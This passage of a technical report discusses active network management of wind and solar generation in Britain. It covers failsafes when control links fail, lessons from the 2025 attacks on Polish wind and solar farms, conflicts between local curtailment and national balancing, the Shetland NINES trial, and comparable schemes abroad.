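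The simplest remedy is to give the panels different delays. If the first farm shuts down after 60 seconds and another follows every 2 seconds, generation falls by 300 MW per minute. The stagger also means that if the link returns after 90 seconds, only about a quarter of the farms have received the order to shut down.

However, the last farm runs without control for two minutes longer than the first. In the invented district from the earlier sections, the flow could rise by up to 2 MW a minute with the flexible wind farm on hold, or up to 4 MW over those two minutes. The DNO should therefore give the shortest delays to farms behind the most heavily loaded lines, which NGED's site-by-site settings allow.

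Generators also need to return at staggered times. NGED's panels cancel a Stage 1 order automatically when the link comes back, so sixty farms could start to increase output at once. That would push up the frequency, which NESO tries to keep below 50.5 Hz.

A second remedy is to hold each generator at its last setpoint for a while or, as in the hold mode of Hood's ANM standard, at its present output. Neither causes an immediate loss of generation, so a brief failure of the control centre would have little effect on frequency. The remaining risk is to the local network. Because NGED curtails in advance, that network should survive the loss of one circuit during the hold, but it might not survive a second loss or a large fall in demand. If the link stays down, the hold therefore has to end in a gradual reduction in output.

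Dividing the scheme limits the damage even if the delays fail. If three separate controllers each manage twenty farms, one failure removes 200 MW instead of 600 MW. Failures will be about three times as frequent, so the generators lose the same amount of energy on average, but the national system can cover three losses of 200 MW on different days much more easily than one of 600 MW.

As with backup links, the parts must be separate in practice, with no shared firewall, power supply or clock. They will still run the same software, so the DNO should update one at a time and watch it before changing the next. Spare copies of a server make it less likely that the whole scheme will stop, but they don't reduce the loss if it does.

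### The attacks on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers disrupted at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that investigated the attacks, states that the farms lost communication with their distribution operators, who could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating, and Poland's transmission operator saw no effect on the stability of the national system.

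The attackers also targeted a manufacturer and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska (2026) later disclosed that a second heat and power plant had been attacked in the same month.

CERT Polska concluded that the attackers could have disrupted generation at the farms with the access they had. Its analysis indicates that losing all 30 farms would not have threatened the stability of the national system in the conditions at the time. Thirty farms would have to produce an average of more than 44 MW each to exceed Britain's 1,320 MW. But a larger attack, or one that coincided with the failure of a big power station, could be more serious.

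The Polish farms could run without supervision because their output didn't depend on the communications link. Under the usual British failsafe, an attack that only cut communications would also cut generation. The failsafe protects a local line during an ordinary radio fault, but it makes a widespread attack on communications more damaging to the national system.

The Polish case shows that 30 farms could run unsupervised on one winter day without destabilising the national system, but this doesn't mean that flexible generators should always keep running. CERT Polska's finding concerns the whole system, so it isn't evidence that every local line would be safe if its generators stopped responding to orders. The substations at such farms are typically unmanned, so an operator who needed to reduce output on a full line might have to send staff or remotely disconnect the whole site.

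### Securing the control channel

False orders could do more harm than missing ones. If someone sent every generator a setpoint of zero, total output could fall within 30 seconds. Delays that start only when a link fails wouldn't slow the fall, because the links would still be working. False permission to run at full output could overload several local networks, although any separate overload protection would still work.

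The control channel therefore needs a way to verify where an order came from and that nobody has altered it. A panel could also limit how fast it accepts reductions, but that would slow genuine orders to relieve an overloaded line. A limit on how many sites the central system can curtail each minute would interfere less with local control, but it would have to run separately from the software that calculates the setpoints so that the same fault or intruder couldn't disable both.

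NGED's control engineers can take a site out of automatic control and send setpoints by hand. This would help if the ANM calculation were wrong, but not if PowerOn or the panel at the site were compromised, because manual setpoints still travel through both.

Separation must also work in the other direction, so that an intruder at one wind farm can't reach the control centre and, through it, all the other farms. Polish distribution operators typically require each farm's link to pass through a serial connection, which CERT Polska says makes an attack on the operators' networks through the farm less likely.

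British cyber rules are starting to treat the amount of power under remote control as a risk in itself. The UK government's *large load controllers* describes a provision in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for organisations that could control 300 MW or more through smart appliances. SD11 has the same figure, but the provision counts appliances in homes and businesses, not wind farms under ANM.

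## When local curtailment works against national balancing

An ANM scheme can interfere with national balancing even when nothing has failed. NESO, the national system operator, pays generators to raise or lower their output so that supply matches demand across Britain. If NESO changes the output of one generator behind a full line, the ANM scheme may change the output of others by the same amount in the opposite direction, leaving the national total unchanged.

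NESO does much of this work in the Balancing Mechanism, a market that opens an hour before each half-hour and closes when the half-hour ends. Generators tell NESO what they expect to produce, then submit bids (prices for producing less) and offers (prices for producing more). NESO accepts the cheapest combination that balances the system. A gas plant will often pay NESO when it produces less, because it saves fuel. A subsidised wind farm usually asks to be paid, because it loses its subsidy on every megawatt-hour it doesn't produce.

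### Paying for a reduction that doesn't last

Suppose a line can export 40 MW. A wind farm with a firm connection produces 20 MW behind it. Newer wind farms with flexible connections could produce 35 MW, but the ANM scheme limits them to the remaining 20 MW. On a windy night when Britain has too much power, NESO pays the firm wind farm £60 per megawatt-hour to reduce its output by 10 MW. The flow on the line falls to 30 MW. The ANM controller responds as it would to a drop in the wind and releases 10 MW from the flexible wind farms, so exports return to 40 MW. NESO is paying £600 an hour, but the national surplus is unchanged, and it must buy another 10 MW reduction somewhere else.

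The scheme may cancel only part of the reduction, because it can fill the gap only with output that it was holding back. If the flexible wind farms could generate only 4 MW more, 6 MW of a 10 MW reduction would remain. Where sensitivity factors differ, the reduction could even cause national output to rise. If the firm wind farm has a factor of 1 and the flexible ones a factor of 0.5, a 10 MW cut at the firm wind farm makes room for 20 MW from the flexible ones, and national output rises by 10 MW.

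Syed and Emhemed (2023), in *ANM*, reproduced the basic conflict on a test copy of an ANM system. A firm generator cut its output from 20 to 11 MW on a simulated instruction from NESO, and the software released two flexible generators and part of a third from curtailment. When the instruction ended and the firm generator returned to 20 MW, flow on the line exceeded the trim threshold and the software curtailed the same generators again.

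### When NESO needs more power

The reverse happens when Britain is short of power and NESO accepts an offer from a firm gas plant behind the same full line. The plant adds 10 MW, which pushes the flow past the trim threshold. The ANM scheme then cuts the flexible wind farms by 10 MW, so gas replaces wind and total national generation is unchanged.

If the gas plant increases its output faster than the wind farms can reduce theirs, the flow may reach the trip threshold. The controller then disconnects all 20 MW of flexible wind, so total output falls by 10 MW when NESO had asked for a 10 MW increase. WSP, Cornwall Insight and Complete Strategy's *Optimal Coordination of Active Network Management Schemes with Balancing Services Markets* (2020) identifies this risk at Seal Sands in north-east England, where a gas plant outside the ANM scheme sells balancing services and can increase output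 faster than the generators in the scheme can reduce theirs.

Timing also affects how much of a balancing service an ANM scheme cancels. One type of frequency response has to arrive within 10 seconds and last for another 20 seconds. A scheme that takes a minute to act is too slow to cancel it, but some British schemes act in under a second. Even the slowest scheme has time to cancel short-term operating reserve, which typically starts within 20 minutes of NESO's call and can last two hours.

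When a line is full, calling on a battery for reserve may give NESO no extra power. Suppose NESO calls on a 10 MW battery with a flexible connection. If the battery is the newest generator in the scheme, its setpoint is zero and it delivers nothing. If there are newer wind farms, the battery discharges at 10 MW and meets its contract, but the scheme curtails the wind farms by the same amount, so NESO gains nothing. Charging has the same problem. If NESO pays the battery to absorb 10 MW of surplus power, the flow on the line falls and the scheme releases 10 MW of wind, so the surplus remains.

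Only the battery that delivers nothing risks losing money. In the Balancing Mechanism, a generator that fails to deliver can't end up better off than if it had delivered, but it faces no further penalty. Frequency response contracts are stricter. The provider earns nothing for the period it missed, and NESO can end the contract if the provider is unavailable more than three times in a month.

An ANM scheme can undo a national service or strengthen it, depending on what limits the local generators. Electricity North West sells a service, CLASS, that slightly lowers the voltage at its substations so that customers use less power. If the limit is a full line, lower demand leaves less room for the generators' output, and an ANM scheme would cut that output and undo the service. If the limit is high voltage, lowering the voltage lets the scheme release generation, and NESO gets a larger response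 than it requested. Electricity North West had no ANM schemes in 2020, so neither effect had arisen there.

### How much does the conflict cost?

National Grid ESO (now NESO) and Western Power Distribution (now NGED) commissioned the 2020 study to find out whether the problem was worth solving. The consultants collected data from every British DNO, defined nine test cases and estimated the cost of the most likely ones. In July 2020, ANM schemes controlled about 1.3 GW of generation. Roughly another 14 GW was behind the same constraints but not controlled by the schemes, which could cancel out the balancing services that these generators sold.

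For the estimate, the consultants took the bids and offers that the operator accepted in 2019, excluding those it probably used to manage transmission constraints. They worked out when wind, solar and gas generators on distribution networks would have been cheap enough for the operator to choose. They assumed that ANM schemes curtail for 1% of the year, at times of high wind and solar output, and that the operator replaces each cancelled megawatt at the highest price it accepted in that half-hour.

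On these assumptions, the operator would have accepted bids from wind farms in 823 half-hours of the year, and ANM schemes would have been curtailing in 40 of them, or 5%. For solar the figure was 40 out of 313, or 13%. Both are well above 1%, because the same weather that fills local lines also gives the country too much power. Gas showed no such pattern, with 72 half-hours out of 8,159, or 0.9%.

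The consultants estimated that cancelled services cost £5.3 million a year. They added £3.2 million for the competition lost when flexible generators stay out of the market, bringing the total to about £8.5 million.

This loss is a projection. It assumes that generators on distribution networks take part widely in the Balancing Mechanism, which few did at the time, and it counts about three times as much ANM generation as had connected. The study also cites an industry finding that conflicts had caused no measurable impact so far and that the known examples were theoretical. But 1% is far too low for some places, such as Orkney, where ANM restricted the Rousay turbine for about 18% of 2018.

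### The options

The August 2020 report recommended only that the project continue. The closing report, which has the same title (Goswell, 2021), compares the remedies the consultants then developed. The consultants scored most remedies from 1 to 5 on five kinds of difficulty, such as the maturity of the technology and the changes needed to regulations, so a lower total is better. The range of benefits reflects prices in 2019 and 2020.

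| Option | Difficulty (out of 25) | Estimated benefit a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ANM with CLASS | 12 | £0.3 million |
| ANM holds back room when the operator orders a reduction | 13 | £31–44 million |
| DNOs send generators forecasts of curtailment | 14 | £79–110 million |
| The operator allows for the risk of curtailment when it buys services | 16 | £104–138 million |
| ANM keeps room free in advance for increases | 16 | Dropped |
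| DNOs fix curtailment before the Balancing Mechanism opens | 19 | Dropped |
| Generators trade network capacity | Not scored | Left to another project |

The consultants dropped two options because the extra curtailment they caused would probably have cancelled out the benefit. They set CLASS aside because only one DNO used it. They recommended the other three scored options for further work without choosing between them. The most valuable options were also the most complicated, and nobody had fully costed any of them.

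The estimated benefits are between 4 and 16 times the £8.5 million estimated the previous August. Goswell's analysis included more services, but these account for less than a fifth of each of the three totals. It also used a different method of estimating when curtailment was likely, and newer data, in which 6.7 GW of generation had joined an ANM scheme or accepted an offer to join one. Because the results are so sensitive to the assumptions, the ranking of the options is more useful than the amounts. About three fifths of the benefit of holding back room comes from greater competition, which is harder to predict than the saving from services that no longer cancel out.

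### Holding back released room

The most direct remedy is to tell the ANM scheme why the flow has fallen. In the opening example, NESO would notify the DNO of the 10 MW reduction when it instructs the firm wind farm. The scheme could then lower its export limit from 40 to 30 MW until the instruction ends, or it could stop the flexible wind farms from raising their combined output. If local demand rose by 3 MW in the meantime, the flexible wind farms could supply it under the lower export limit, but not if their output were capped.

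Between June 2022 and May 2023, NGED, NESO, WSP and Smarter Grid Solutions built the second version, called hold mode (unrelated to the hold mode in NGED's control panels). Syed and Emhemed report 20 test scenarios. In one, two firm generators reduced their output from 20 and 21 MW to 15 MW each, a total cut of 11 MW. Hold mode kept the flexible generators' combined output from rising. When one flexible generator stopped producing, the software gave its share to another, so that energy wasn't lost from the local line as well.

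About 4 MW of the reduction was still lost. The firm generators had to start reducing output before the time in NESO's instruction to reach 15 MW by then, but hold mode did not begin until that time. In between, the software detected the falling flow and released other generators from curtailment. Starting hold mode earlier would fix this, but the DNO would need to know how quickly each generator changes its output, which is information NESO has.

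These tests show that the logic works, but not how well it would work on a real network. The engineers ran them offline with simulated data and tested only reductions in output. Their first version of the logic caused unwanted curtailment. They had also planned to calculate the financial effect on generators, but they lacked records of past curtailment and several kinds of price data. At the project's webinar, one participant doubted that hold mode would work as described where a scheme curtails generators according to their effect on each constraint, rather than purely by LIFO. The team replied that its scenarios were fairly high-level, which leaves the question open for meshed networks.

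Hold mode also raises a contractual problem. The owners of the flexible wind farms agreed to curtailment when the network is full, but now the line has 10 MW to spare and they still can't use it. The *Primacy Rules Framework* (2025) from ENA, the trade association for Britain's network companies, accepts that the owners may be entitled to compensation, depending on how the industry interprets the DCUSA and their connection agreements. It adds that compensation wouldn't change the overall economic case, since it only moves money from one party to another.

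### Barring generators or warning them

NESO can also avoid the conflict by not buying services in ANM areas. A 2016 tender for fast frequency response excluded equipment in "an existing area of Active Network Management". In 2020 the operator launched a service for reducing generation when demand was low, and barred generators whose connection agreements placed them in an ANM scheme.

A ban on flexible generators prevents the battery with a setpoint of zero from selling reserve it can't deliver. It doesn't address the firm wind farm in the opening example, whose output the scheme replaces. A ban on everyone in the area would cover both, but it would exclude many generators all year because of conflicts that might arise in only a few hours. The wider ban is also hard to enforce, because a generator with a firm connection can end up in an ANM area when a neighbour accepts a flexible connection,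 and DNOs have no formal duty to tell it.

Forecasts would allow narrower restrictions. If a DNO could predict a day ahead which lines would be full in each half-hour, generators could decide when to sell services, or NESO could avoid buying them from generators on those lines. If generators made the decision, one that relied on a poor forecast would bear the cost of failing to deliver. If NESO allowed for the curtailment risk instead, it would pay for the service as if it had been delivered, and consumers would bear the cost.

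According to ENA, NESO knows whether a generator that sells it services has a curtailable connection, but not whether that generator shares a constraint with other generators that have one. DNOs need to know where NESO is buying services. DNV's *Primacy Rules Cost Benefit Analysis* (2022) also considers having the operator buy more reserve than it needs, to make up for what ANM cancels.

### Who should have priority?

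Network companies call the rules for settling such conflicts primacy rules. ENA's framework reaches opposite answers for increases and reductions in generation.

When a line has no room for more generation, ENA favours giving the DNO priority and having NESO buy its reserve elsewhere. To make room for 10 MW of reserve behind the full line, the DNO would have to curtail 10 MW of wind for as long as NESO might need the reserve. NESO would then have to replace that wind from another part of the country, where it could have bought the reserve instead. ENA estimates the annual cost at about £26 million if NESO buys elsewhere and £40 million if the DNO makes room.

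When NESO reduces a generator's output, ENA favours giving NESO priority, with the ANM scheme keeping the freed capacity on the line unused. If NESO made the reduction elsewhere, the line would still be full and the flexible wind farms would stay curtailed. Holding them at the same level therefore leaves them no worse off than in that case, although they would produce more if the scheme let them use the freed capacity.

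Inertia may be an exception. NESO could ask a plant with heavy rotating machinery to increase output and a solar park behind the same constraint to reduce it. Exports wouldn't change, but the system would gain inertia.

Adoption has been slow. SP Energy Networks' *ONP P5 trial learnings report* (2023) quotes an instruction to ENA, in a 2021 government and regulatory plan, to develop and implement primacy rules by April 2023, when the next price-control period began. The trial concerned a conflict between the Balancing Mechanism and flexibility that a DNO buys, and did not cover ANM. In January 2025, ENA wrote that ANM systems didn't yet work in the way needed to hold back room.

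There has been some progress since. SP Electricity North West's *Operational Decision Making Framework* (2026) states that rules are in place to coordinate its flexibility services with NESO's, though it doesn't mention ANM in that context. But in April 2026, ENA (2026) told NESO that primacy rules "must be developed and applied" before its members could have more confidence in NESO's plans to reform dispatch. Holding back room therefore seems unlikely to have become normal practice by then.

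### Dumfries and Galloway

A more ambitious remedy is for NESO to send its instructions through the DNO's own scheme. SP Energy Networks planned to do this in Dumfries and Galloway, in south-west Scotland, with £8 million of funding approved by Ofgem. WSP, Cornwall Insight and Complete Strategy wrote in 2020 that the scheme would cover 11 grid supply points on the boundary with the transmission grid. About 500 MW of generation was already connected in the area and another 400 MW had contracts.

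The area's existing system protected the transmission grid by disconnecting whole generators. It could disconnect five sites with a total capacity of 120 MW. The new scheme would reduce output instead, and could choose sites by LIFO, smallest total cut, cost, or a mixture of these.

The national operator was developing a system to manage transmission constraints, the Generation Export Management System (GEMS). GEMS would determine what change the transmission grid needed and send instructions to generators on the distribution network through SP Energy Networks' scheme. Under one proposal, the scheme would normally use all the available capacity. When the operator accepted a bid or called on a balancing service, the scheme would hold capacity back until the instruction ended. SP Energy Networks could overrule the operator if the instruction would cause problems on its own network.

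This arrangement gives one controller both the local measurements and the national instruction, so it doesn't have to infer why a flow has changed. It also combines two sets of payment rules, because GEMS was to compensate generators for curtailment and DNO schemes don't. A wind farm could receive the same setpoint on two nights and be entitled to payment for only one, so the records would have to show which operator required each curtailment. In August 2020, the companies had not yet agreed how the two systems would interact.

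### Technical limits at the transmission boundary

ANM has also become a way to manage the transmission grid where no GEMS exists. A technical limit is a cap, agreed with NESO, on the flow between a distribution network and the transmission grid. It lets generators connect before the transmission company finishes the reinforcement they need, if they accept curtailment until then. ENA describes the limits as temporary, but some could last until the end of the 2030s.

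The ANM scheme treats the boundary like any other constraint point, so it may curtail any generator below it that contributes to the flow. DNOs were already doing something similar before 2021. Northern Powergrid's scheme at Blyth, for example, limited exports from three generators with a combined capacity of 550 MW because of the transformers connecting them to the transmission grid.

A technical limit can widen the conflict with balancing because every generator below the grid supply point shares the constraint. Suppose the limit is 100 MW, exports have reached it, and NESO pays a firm generator below the grid supply point to reduce its output by 10 MW to relieve a transmission line further away. If other generators are being curtailed and the scheme does not hold back the freed capacity, it lets them produce more until exports return to 100 MW. The load on the distant line therefore does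 not fall.

Whether a wind farm is paid for curtailment also depends on which network it connects to. If it connects directly to the transmission grid, NESO pays it through the Balancing Mechanism to reduce output when a line is full. A wind farm on the distribution network under a technical limit may load the same line, but it usually receives nothing when the ANM scheme curtails it.

### Who pays for the missing energy?

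A wind farm usually sells its output in advance to an electricity supplier. After each half-hour, a process called settlement compares what each supplier bought and sold with what its generators and customers produced and used. A supplier that is short pays the imbalance price for the difference, and one with a surplus receives that price.

ELEXON's *Active management of distributed generation*, written around 2015 by the company that runs settlement, explains that ANM operates outside the national balancing process. So when a scheme cuts a wind farm's output, settlement doesn't adjust the supplier's position, and the supplier is left with the imbalance. The wind farm loses the sale. Suppliers can pass some of the risk on to the wind farm through the price or terms they offer.

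Suppose a supplier has agreed to buy a wind farm's output at £70 per megawatt-hour, and an ANM scheme cuts that output by 4 MW for half an hour. The supplier is 2 megawatt-hours short. It saves the £140 it would have paid the wind farm, but has to pay the imbalance price for the missing energy. If that price is £100 per megawatt-hour, the supplier pays £200 and is £60 worse off. If the price is £20, it pays £40 and is £100 better off. The wind farm loses £140 either way. Low prices are probably more common during these cuts, since many cuts happen when it is windy across the country, but a local line can also be full when Britain as a whole is short of power.

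The same rules let other parties gain when balancing and ANM conflict. In the opening example, the firm wind farm receives NESO's payment and the flexible wind farms sell an extra 10 MW. If their suppliers hadn't expected that output, those suppliers receive the imbalance price for it. Consumers pay for both the reduction that had no effect and the one NESO buys to replace it.

ELEXON thought the effect on settlement was small while the volumes were small, but expected it to matter more as ANM grew. It outlined two possible reforms. Under the first, DNOs would pay generators for curtailment up to an agreed cap, and suppliers would still carry the imbalance. Under the second, generators would submit bids and offers to a local market that NESO could also use through the DNO, and settlement would correct the supplier's position after each ANM action. The second reform would also let NESO see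 the DNOs' balancing actions, to which ELEXON said it was "essentially blind".

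## Other schemes in Britain and abroad

Shetland had no connection to the national grid until recently, so local curtailment there couldn't work against national balancing. SSEN extended ANM from Orkney to Shetland through Northern Isles New Energy Solutions (NINES), a five-year, £18 million trial described in SSEN's *Northern Isles New Energy Solutions project* (2017). Two power stations had to keep the frequency steady and hold reserve for the whole system, so the limits on wind came mainly from system stability and seldom from line ratings.

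### Four rules for an isolated system

The main suppliers were a power station at Lerwick, gas turbines at the Sullom Voe oil terminal, and the Burradale wind farm, which had a firm connection. In *ANM Operational Effectiveness Report*, Kockar, Xu and colleagues list the flexible generators that NINES added, which were wind farms of 0.5, 3 and 4.5 MW and a 0.5 MW group of tidal turbines. The University of Strathclyde used simulations to write rules for their maximum combined output. In the table, *S* is the output of Sullom Voe, *B* is the output of Burradale and *D* is total demand, all in MW.

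| Rule | Maximum output of the flexible generators | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sullom Voe | Zero if Sullom Voe is disconnected | Its turbines provide most of the reserve |
| Frequency | 14.3 − *B* − margin | Keep frequency within 1 Hz of normal if all wind and tidal output stops |
| Reserve | 20 − *S* − *B* − margin | Let Sullom Voe replace that output without exceeding 20 MW |
| Voltage | 0.6 × *D* − *S* − *B* − margin | Keep Lerwick supplying at least 40% of demand, to support voltage in the south |

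The lowest result applied. The 20 MW limit in the reserve rule came from Sullom Voe's connection. Staff at Lerwick could not see Sullom Voe's output above 20 MW. At 21 MW a timer started that would trip it after 990 seconds, and at 23 MW protection disconnected it immediately.

The frequency rule never limited the flexible generators. With Burradale at its full 3.7 MW and a margin of 1 MW, it allowed 9.6 MW, more than they could produce together.

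The reserve and voltage rules caused trouble because of the way Sullom Voe responded to wind. Suppose demand is 30 MW, Sullom Voe produces 12 MW, Burradale produces 3 MW and the flexible generators produce 2 MW. With no margin, the voltage rule allows the flexible generators 18 − 12 − 3 = 3 MW. When the wind picks up, they increase their output to 3 MW, and Sullom Voe's fast governors, which adjust the turbines to match demand, reduce its output to 11 MW. The flexible generators' limit then rises to 18 − 11 − 3 = 4 MW because they used the extra megawatt.

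The same feedback works in reverse when the controller cuts a megawatt of wind. Sullom Voe then produces a megawatt more, which lowers the limit by a megawatt, so the controller has to cut again. Kockar and colleagues report that the flexible generators tended to be either fully released or fully curtailed.

Uncontrolled release was the more dangerous of the two. Enough wind could push Sullom Voe below its minimum output and trigger its reverse-power protection. Losing Sullom Voe would then force all the flexible generators to zero, and the frequency would probably fall too far.

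On 1 September 2015 SSEN added a new rule:

maximum output = *S* + *A* − *S*ₘᵢₙ − margin

*A* is the present output of the flexible generators and *S*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest output that Sullom Voe should run at. If *S*ₘᵢₙ is 8 MW, the example gives 12 + 2 − 8 = 6 MW. When the flexible generators produce another megawatt and Sullom Voe produces one less, the result is still 6 MW. The rule removes the feedback because it adds the two outputs together, so a rise in one offsets an equal fall in the other.

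SSEN disabled the reserve and voltage rules in the ANM system by giving them large negative margins, so that they never produced the lowest limit. On one day in 2016 the margins were −13 and −10 MW. SSEN kept both rules in its other operating tools. The original rules described safe conditions reasonably well, but did not account for how another power station's controls would react when the software enforced them.

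### What the wind farms produced

The revised rule kept the flexible generators within their limit but still curtailed a lot of wind power. In 2016 the 3 MW Luggie's Knowe wind farm exported about 7.5 gigawatt-hours and lost 1.94 gigawatt-hours to curtailment, or 21% of what it could have produced. SSEN was still commissioning it at the start of that year.

The smaller North Hoo wind farm had started up a year before Luggie's Knowe but was behind it in the LIFO order. On 14 October 2016, the controller shut North Hoo down for about 60% of the day while Luggie's Knowe kept running at reduced output.

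Utility Week's *Shetland Islands smart grid trial hailed as success* repeats SSEN's statement that renewables could now meet up to 30% of the islands' energy needs. Kockar and colleagues put the share at about 10% in 2015/16 and expected about 12% the following year, so the 30% presumably refers to the hours when renewables' share is highest.

### Why people took the battery back

NINES was also SSEN's first attempt to have an ANM system control demand as well as generation. The project installed a lead-acid battery at Lerwick that could deliver 1 MW for three hours. The software planned the battery's charging a day ahead, using forecasts of wind and demand. These schedules ran for four months (SSEN, 2017), and from June 2015 staff set the schedule by hand.

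| | Software's schedules | Manual schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Charge and discharge cycles | 98 | 190 |
| Energy delivered | 138.7 MWh | 491 MWh |
| Average per cycle | 1.4 MWh | 2.6 MWh |
| Share of the 3 MWh used | 47.2% | 86.1% |

One cause was that the software used 3 MWh as both the energy needed to charge the battery and the energy it could deliver. The battery returned only 75% of what it took in, so it needed 4 MWh of charging to deliver 3 MWh, and the software never planned a full recharge. The software also assumed that Sullom Voe's output was constant, which made its forecasts of curtailment wrong. Under the much simpler manual schedule, the battery discharged at the daily peak and charged when demand was low. On one day this lowered the peak from 23.86 to 22.86 MW.

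Neither schedule reduced wind curtailment much. Under the old rules, charging the battery could make curtailment worse, because an extra megawatt of demand raised Sullom Voe's output by a megawatt, which lowered the reserve limit by 1 MW and the voltage limit by 0.4 MW. Under the new rule, each megawatt of charging made room for a megawatt of wind. But only about 53 MWh of the 940 MWh that charged the battery between September 2015 and November 2016 was wind that the controller would otherwise have curtailed. For the first five months there was only half a megawatt of flexible wind to curtail, and the schedule didn't respond to curtailment.

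SSEN therefore developed a real-time rule that matches the battery's charging rate to the power being curtailed at that moment, up to what the battery can accept. The battery can accept 1 MW until it is 80% full, 0.66 MW from 80% to 90%, and 0.33 MW above 90%. Kockar and colleagues estimate that the rule could save 1.2 gigawatt-hours a year, about 28 times the annual rate in the trial. The estimate assumes 300 full cycles charged entirely with wind power that would otherwise be lost, so it is closer to a maximum than a forecast.

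Household heating had similar results. SSEN had planned for 750 homes and a large district-heating store, but connected 234 homes and never integrated the store. Over a year, the heaters on flexible schedules drew about 730 MWh, of which 77 MWh would otherwise have been curtailed. Their measured consumption at night was about half what the software had scheduled. On average, only about 60% of the devices in each group returned data, so SSEN couldn't tell how much of the shortfall was real.

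Shetland now has a cable to the mainland, so its controls have had to change again. According to SSEN's *DSO Powering Change* (2026), the current system coordinates local generators and batteries with NESO and keeps within the cable's capacity limits.

### How much ANM does Britain have now?

British DNOs publish enough to show that ANM has become ordinary, but not enough to add up a national total. Some count sites under control, while others count capacity that connected early or the number of schemes. UK Power Networks' *DSO Performance Panel Report* (2026), National Grid DSO's *DSO Performance Panel Report* (2026) and SP ENW's *DSO Performance Panel Submission* (2026) cover the same year as SSEN's document. (DSO stands for distribution system operator, the part of a DNO that plans and runs the network.)

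| Company | Scale in 2025/26 | Latest figure related to curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| UK Power Networks | 853 MW of flexible connections at 78 sites | 98.6% availability |
| National Grid | 21 live ANM schemes; 306.4 MW connected early | 835 GWh avoided during planned outages |
| SSEN | 10 ANM systems at grid supply points; 331.4 MW connected early | 1,346 instructions during outages |
| SP Electricity North West | First ANM connection | 0.5% of potential energy lost |

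UK Power Networks' flexible connections grew to 853 MW from 458 MW at 55 sites a year earlier. The company separately reports that its ANM software controls 500 MW of generation, so not all of the 853 MW is generation that the software can curtail. Average availability was higher in eastern England (98.9%) than in the south-east (94.3%).

Changing how a network is connected can sometimes reduce curtailment better than software. Near Peterborough, wind and solar farms were filling a constrained circuit. UK Power Networks moved a switching point so that customers on a neighbouring circuit drew their power from the constrained circuit instead. This added about 5 MW of summer demand, and the company plans to repeat the switch every year.

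The 835 GWh in National Grid's row is curtailment avoided through better planning of maintenance, not energy saved by ANM. National Grid DSO had announced earlier that it avoided 450 GWh in six months, which it equated to 20% of all the curtailment for maintenance and upgrades in the previous year. That implies a total of about 2,250 GWh for that year, which NGED's estimates leave out because they assume an intact network.

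SSEN's 1,346 instructions also concern outages. SSEN's *DSO Performance Report* (2026) defines them as orders to its ANM customers, so the count doesn't measure the energy lost. SP Electricity North West reports the share of energy lost, but only for one new connection. The company says this site connected three years sooner and saved £3.2 million.

### Three foreign designs

All of these British schemes give a setpoint to a known site under contract. Australia, Germany and the United States delegate the work differently:

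| Design | Signal | Interval | If the signal is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, flexible exports | Maximum export from the home | About every five minutes | Export limit drops to 1.5 kW |
| Germany, ripple control | 100, 60, 30 or 0% of capacity | Only when needed | The last order normally stays in force |
| United States, scheduled limit | Export limits written into the contract | Fixed in advance | No live signal to lose |
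| United States, live control | A setpoint, as in Britain | Near real time | Typically a preset lower limit |

#### Rooftop solar in Australia

Rooftop solar can supply most of South Australia's electricity demand on mild, sunny days. New customers of SA Power Networks, the state's DNO, can accept a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW or a flexible one that varies between 1.5 and 10 kW on each phase. The DNO sends the limit over the internet, and the inverter (the device that converts solar power to alternating current) controls exports to stay within it.

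The limit applies to the power the home exports. If the panels produce 7 kW and the household uses 2 kW, the home exports 5 kW. When the limit drops to 1.5 kW, the inverter reduces production to 3.5 kW. If somebody then turns on a 2 kW heater, production can rise to 5.5 kW.

Losing the signal affects a household less than it affects a British wind farm whose failsafe is zero. The household can still use its own solar power and export 1.5 kW, because the DNO has allowed for every home to export that much. But if the DNO's server failed while 100,000 homes were each exporting 5 kW, their total exports would fall by 350 MW.

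Some Australian states also have separate emergency powers to curtail solar generation. Since September 2020, new solar systems in South Australia have had to be capable of remote disconnection, so that the national market operator can order a reduction when demand on the grid is dangerously low. The state first used this power on 14 March 2021, when it removed about 70 MW of solar for roughly an hour. It used the power again in November 2022, after a storm cut the state off from the rest of the national grid for a week. Victoria has required a similar emergency backstop on new household systems since October 2024.

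Many older systems can't receive an order. SA Power Networks can still shut some of them down by raising the voltage at its substations, because inverters disconnect when the voltage is too high. This reaches thousands of homes without a communications link, but the company can't choose which ones.

UK Power Networks consulted SA Power Networks about managing household solar. The Australian company stressed the need for a solution before the problem appears, which makes sense when the alternative is replacing equipment in people's homes.

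#### Stepped orders in Germany

German network operators have long been able to curtail small generators remotely. Many of these generators receive the signal by ripple control, a tone sent along the power lines, or by a similar broadcast on long-wave radio. The receiver has a few relays, usually for limits of 100, 60, 30 and 0% of the plant's capacity.

These steps are coarse. A 50 kW solar roof producing 45 kW has to drop to 30 kW at the first step, even if the network needs a reduction of only 5 kW. The signal is also one-way, so the operator has to infer from other measurements whether the plant reduced its output. If the receiver misses the signal, the plant keeps running, which is the opposite of the usual British failsafe and leaves the risk with the network.

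Germany also generally pays generators for curtailment that the network requires, so network customers bear the cost. In 2024, curtailment was around 9 terawatt-hours, between 3 and 4% of renewable output. Most of that was wind, and much of it relieved the transmission grid, so the figure is a poor measure of ripple control of small solar plants.

Cyprus publishes separate figures for curtailment by setpoint and by disconnection. Its DNO sends setpoints to larger solar plants and can cut off other systems by ripple control or over the internet. On 1 April 2026, according to EAC's *PV Generation Curtailment Report* (2026), the DNO curtailed 409.7 of an estimated 856.7 MWh, or 48% of the day's solar energy. Almost all the reduction came from plants that could receive a setpoint. The cut-offs lasted only 45 minutes and accounted for 3.5 MWh through ripple control and 3.3 MWh through internet-connected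 switches. On 1 March, setpoints alone had removed 22% of the day's solar energy, which EAC attributed to low demand on the whole system.

European rules allow more than one design. *EU DSO Entity updates* (Benedict, 2026) lists site controllers, remote reduction by the operator, protection and ANM as acceptable ways to limit a site's output, alone or in combination.

#### Flexible interconnection in the United States

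American rules for connecting generators differ between states and utilities. California allows a developer to accept a limited generation profile, a schedule of export limits for different times of the year. A solar and battery site might export less around midday in spring, when the line is likely to be full, and more in the evening. A certified controller at the site enforces the schedule, so the utility doesn't have to send it instructions.

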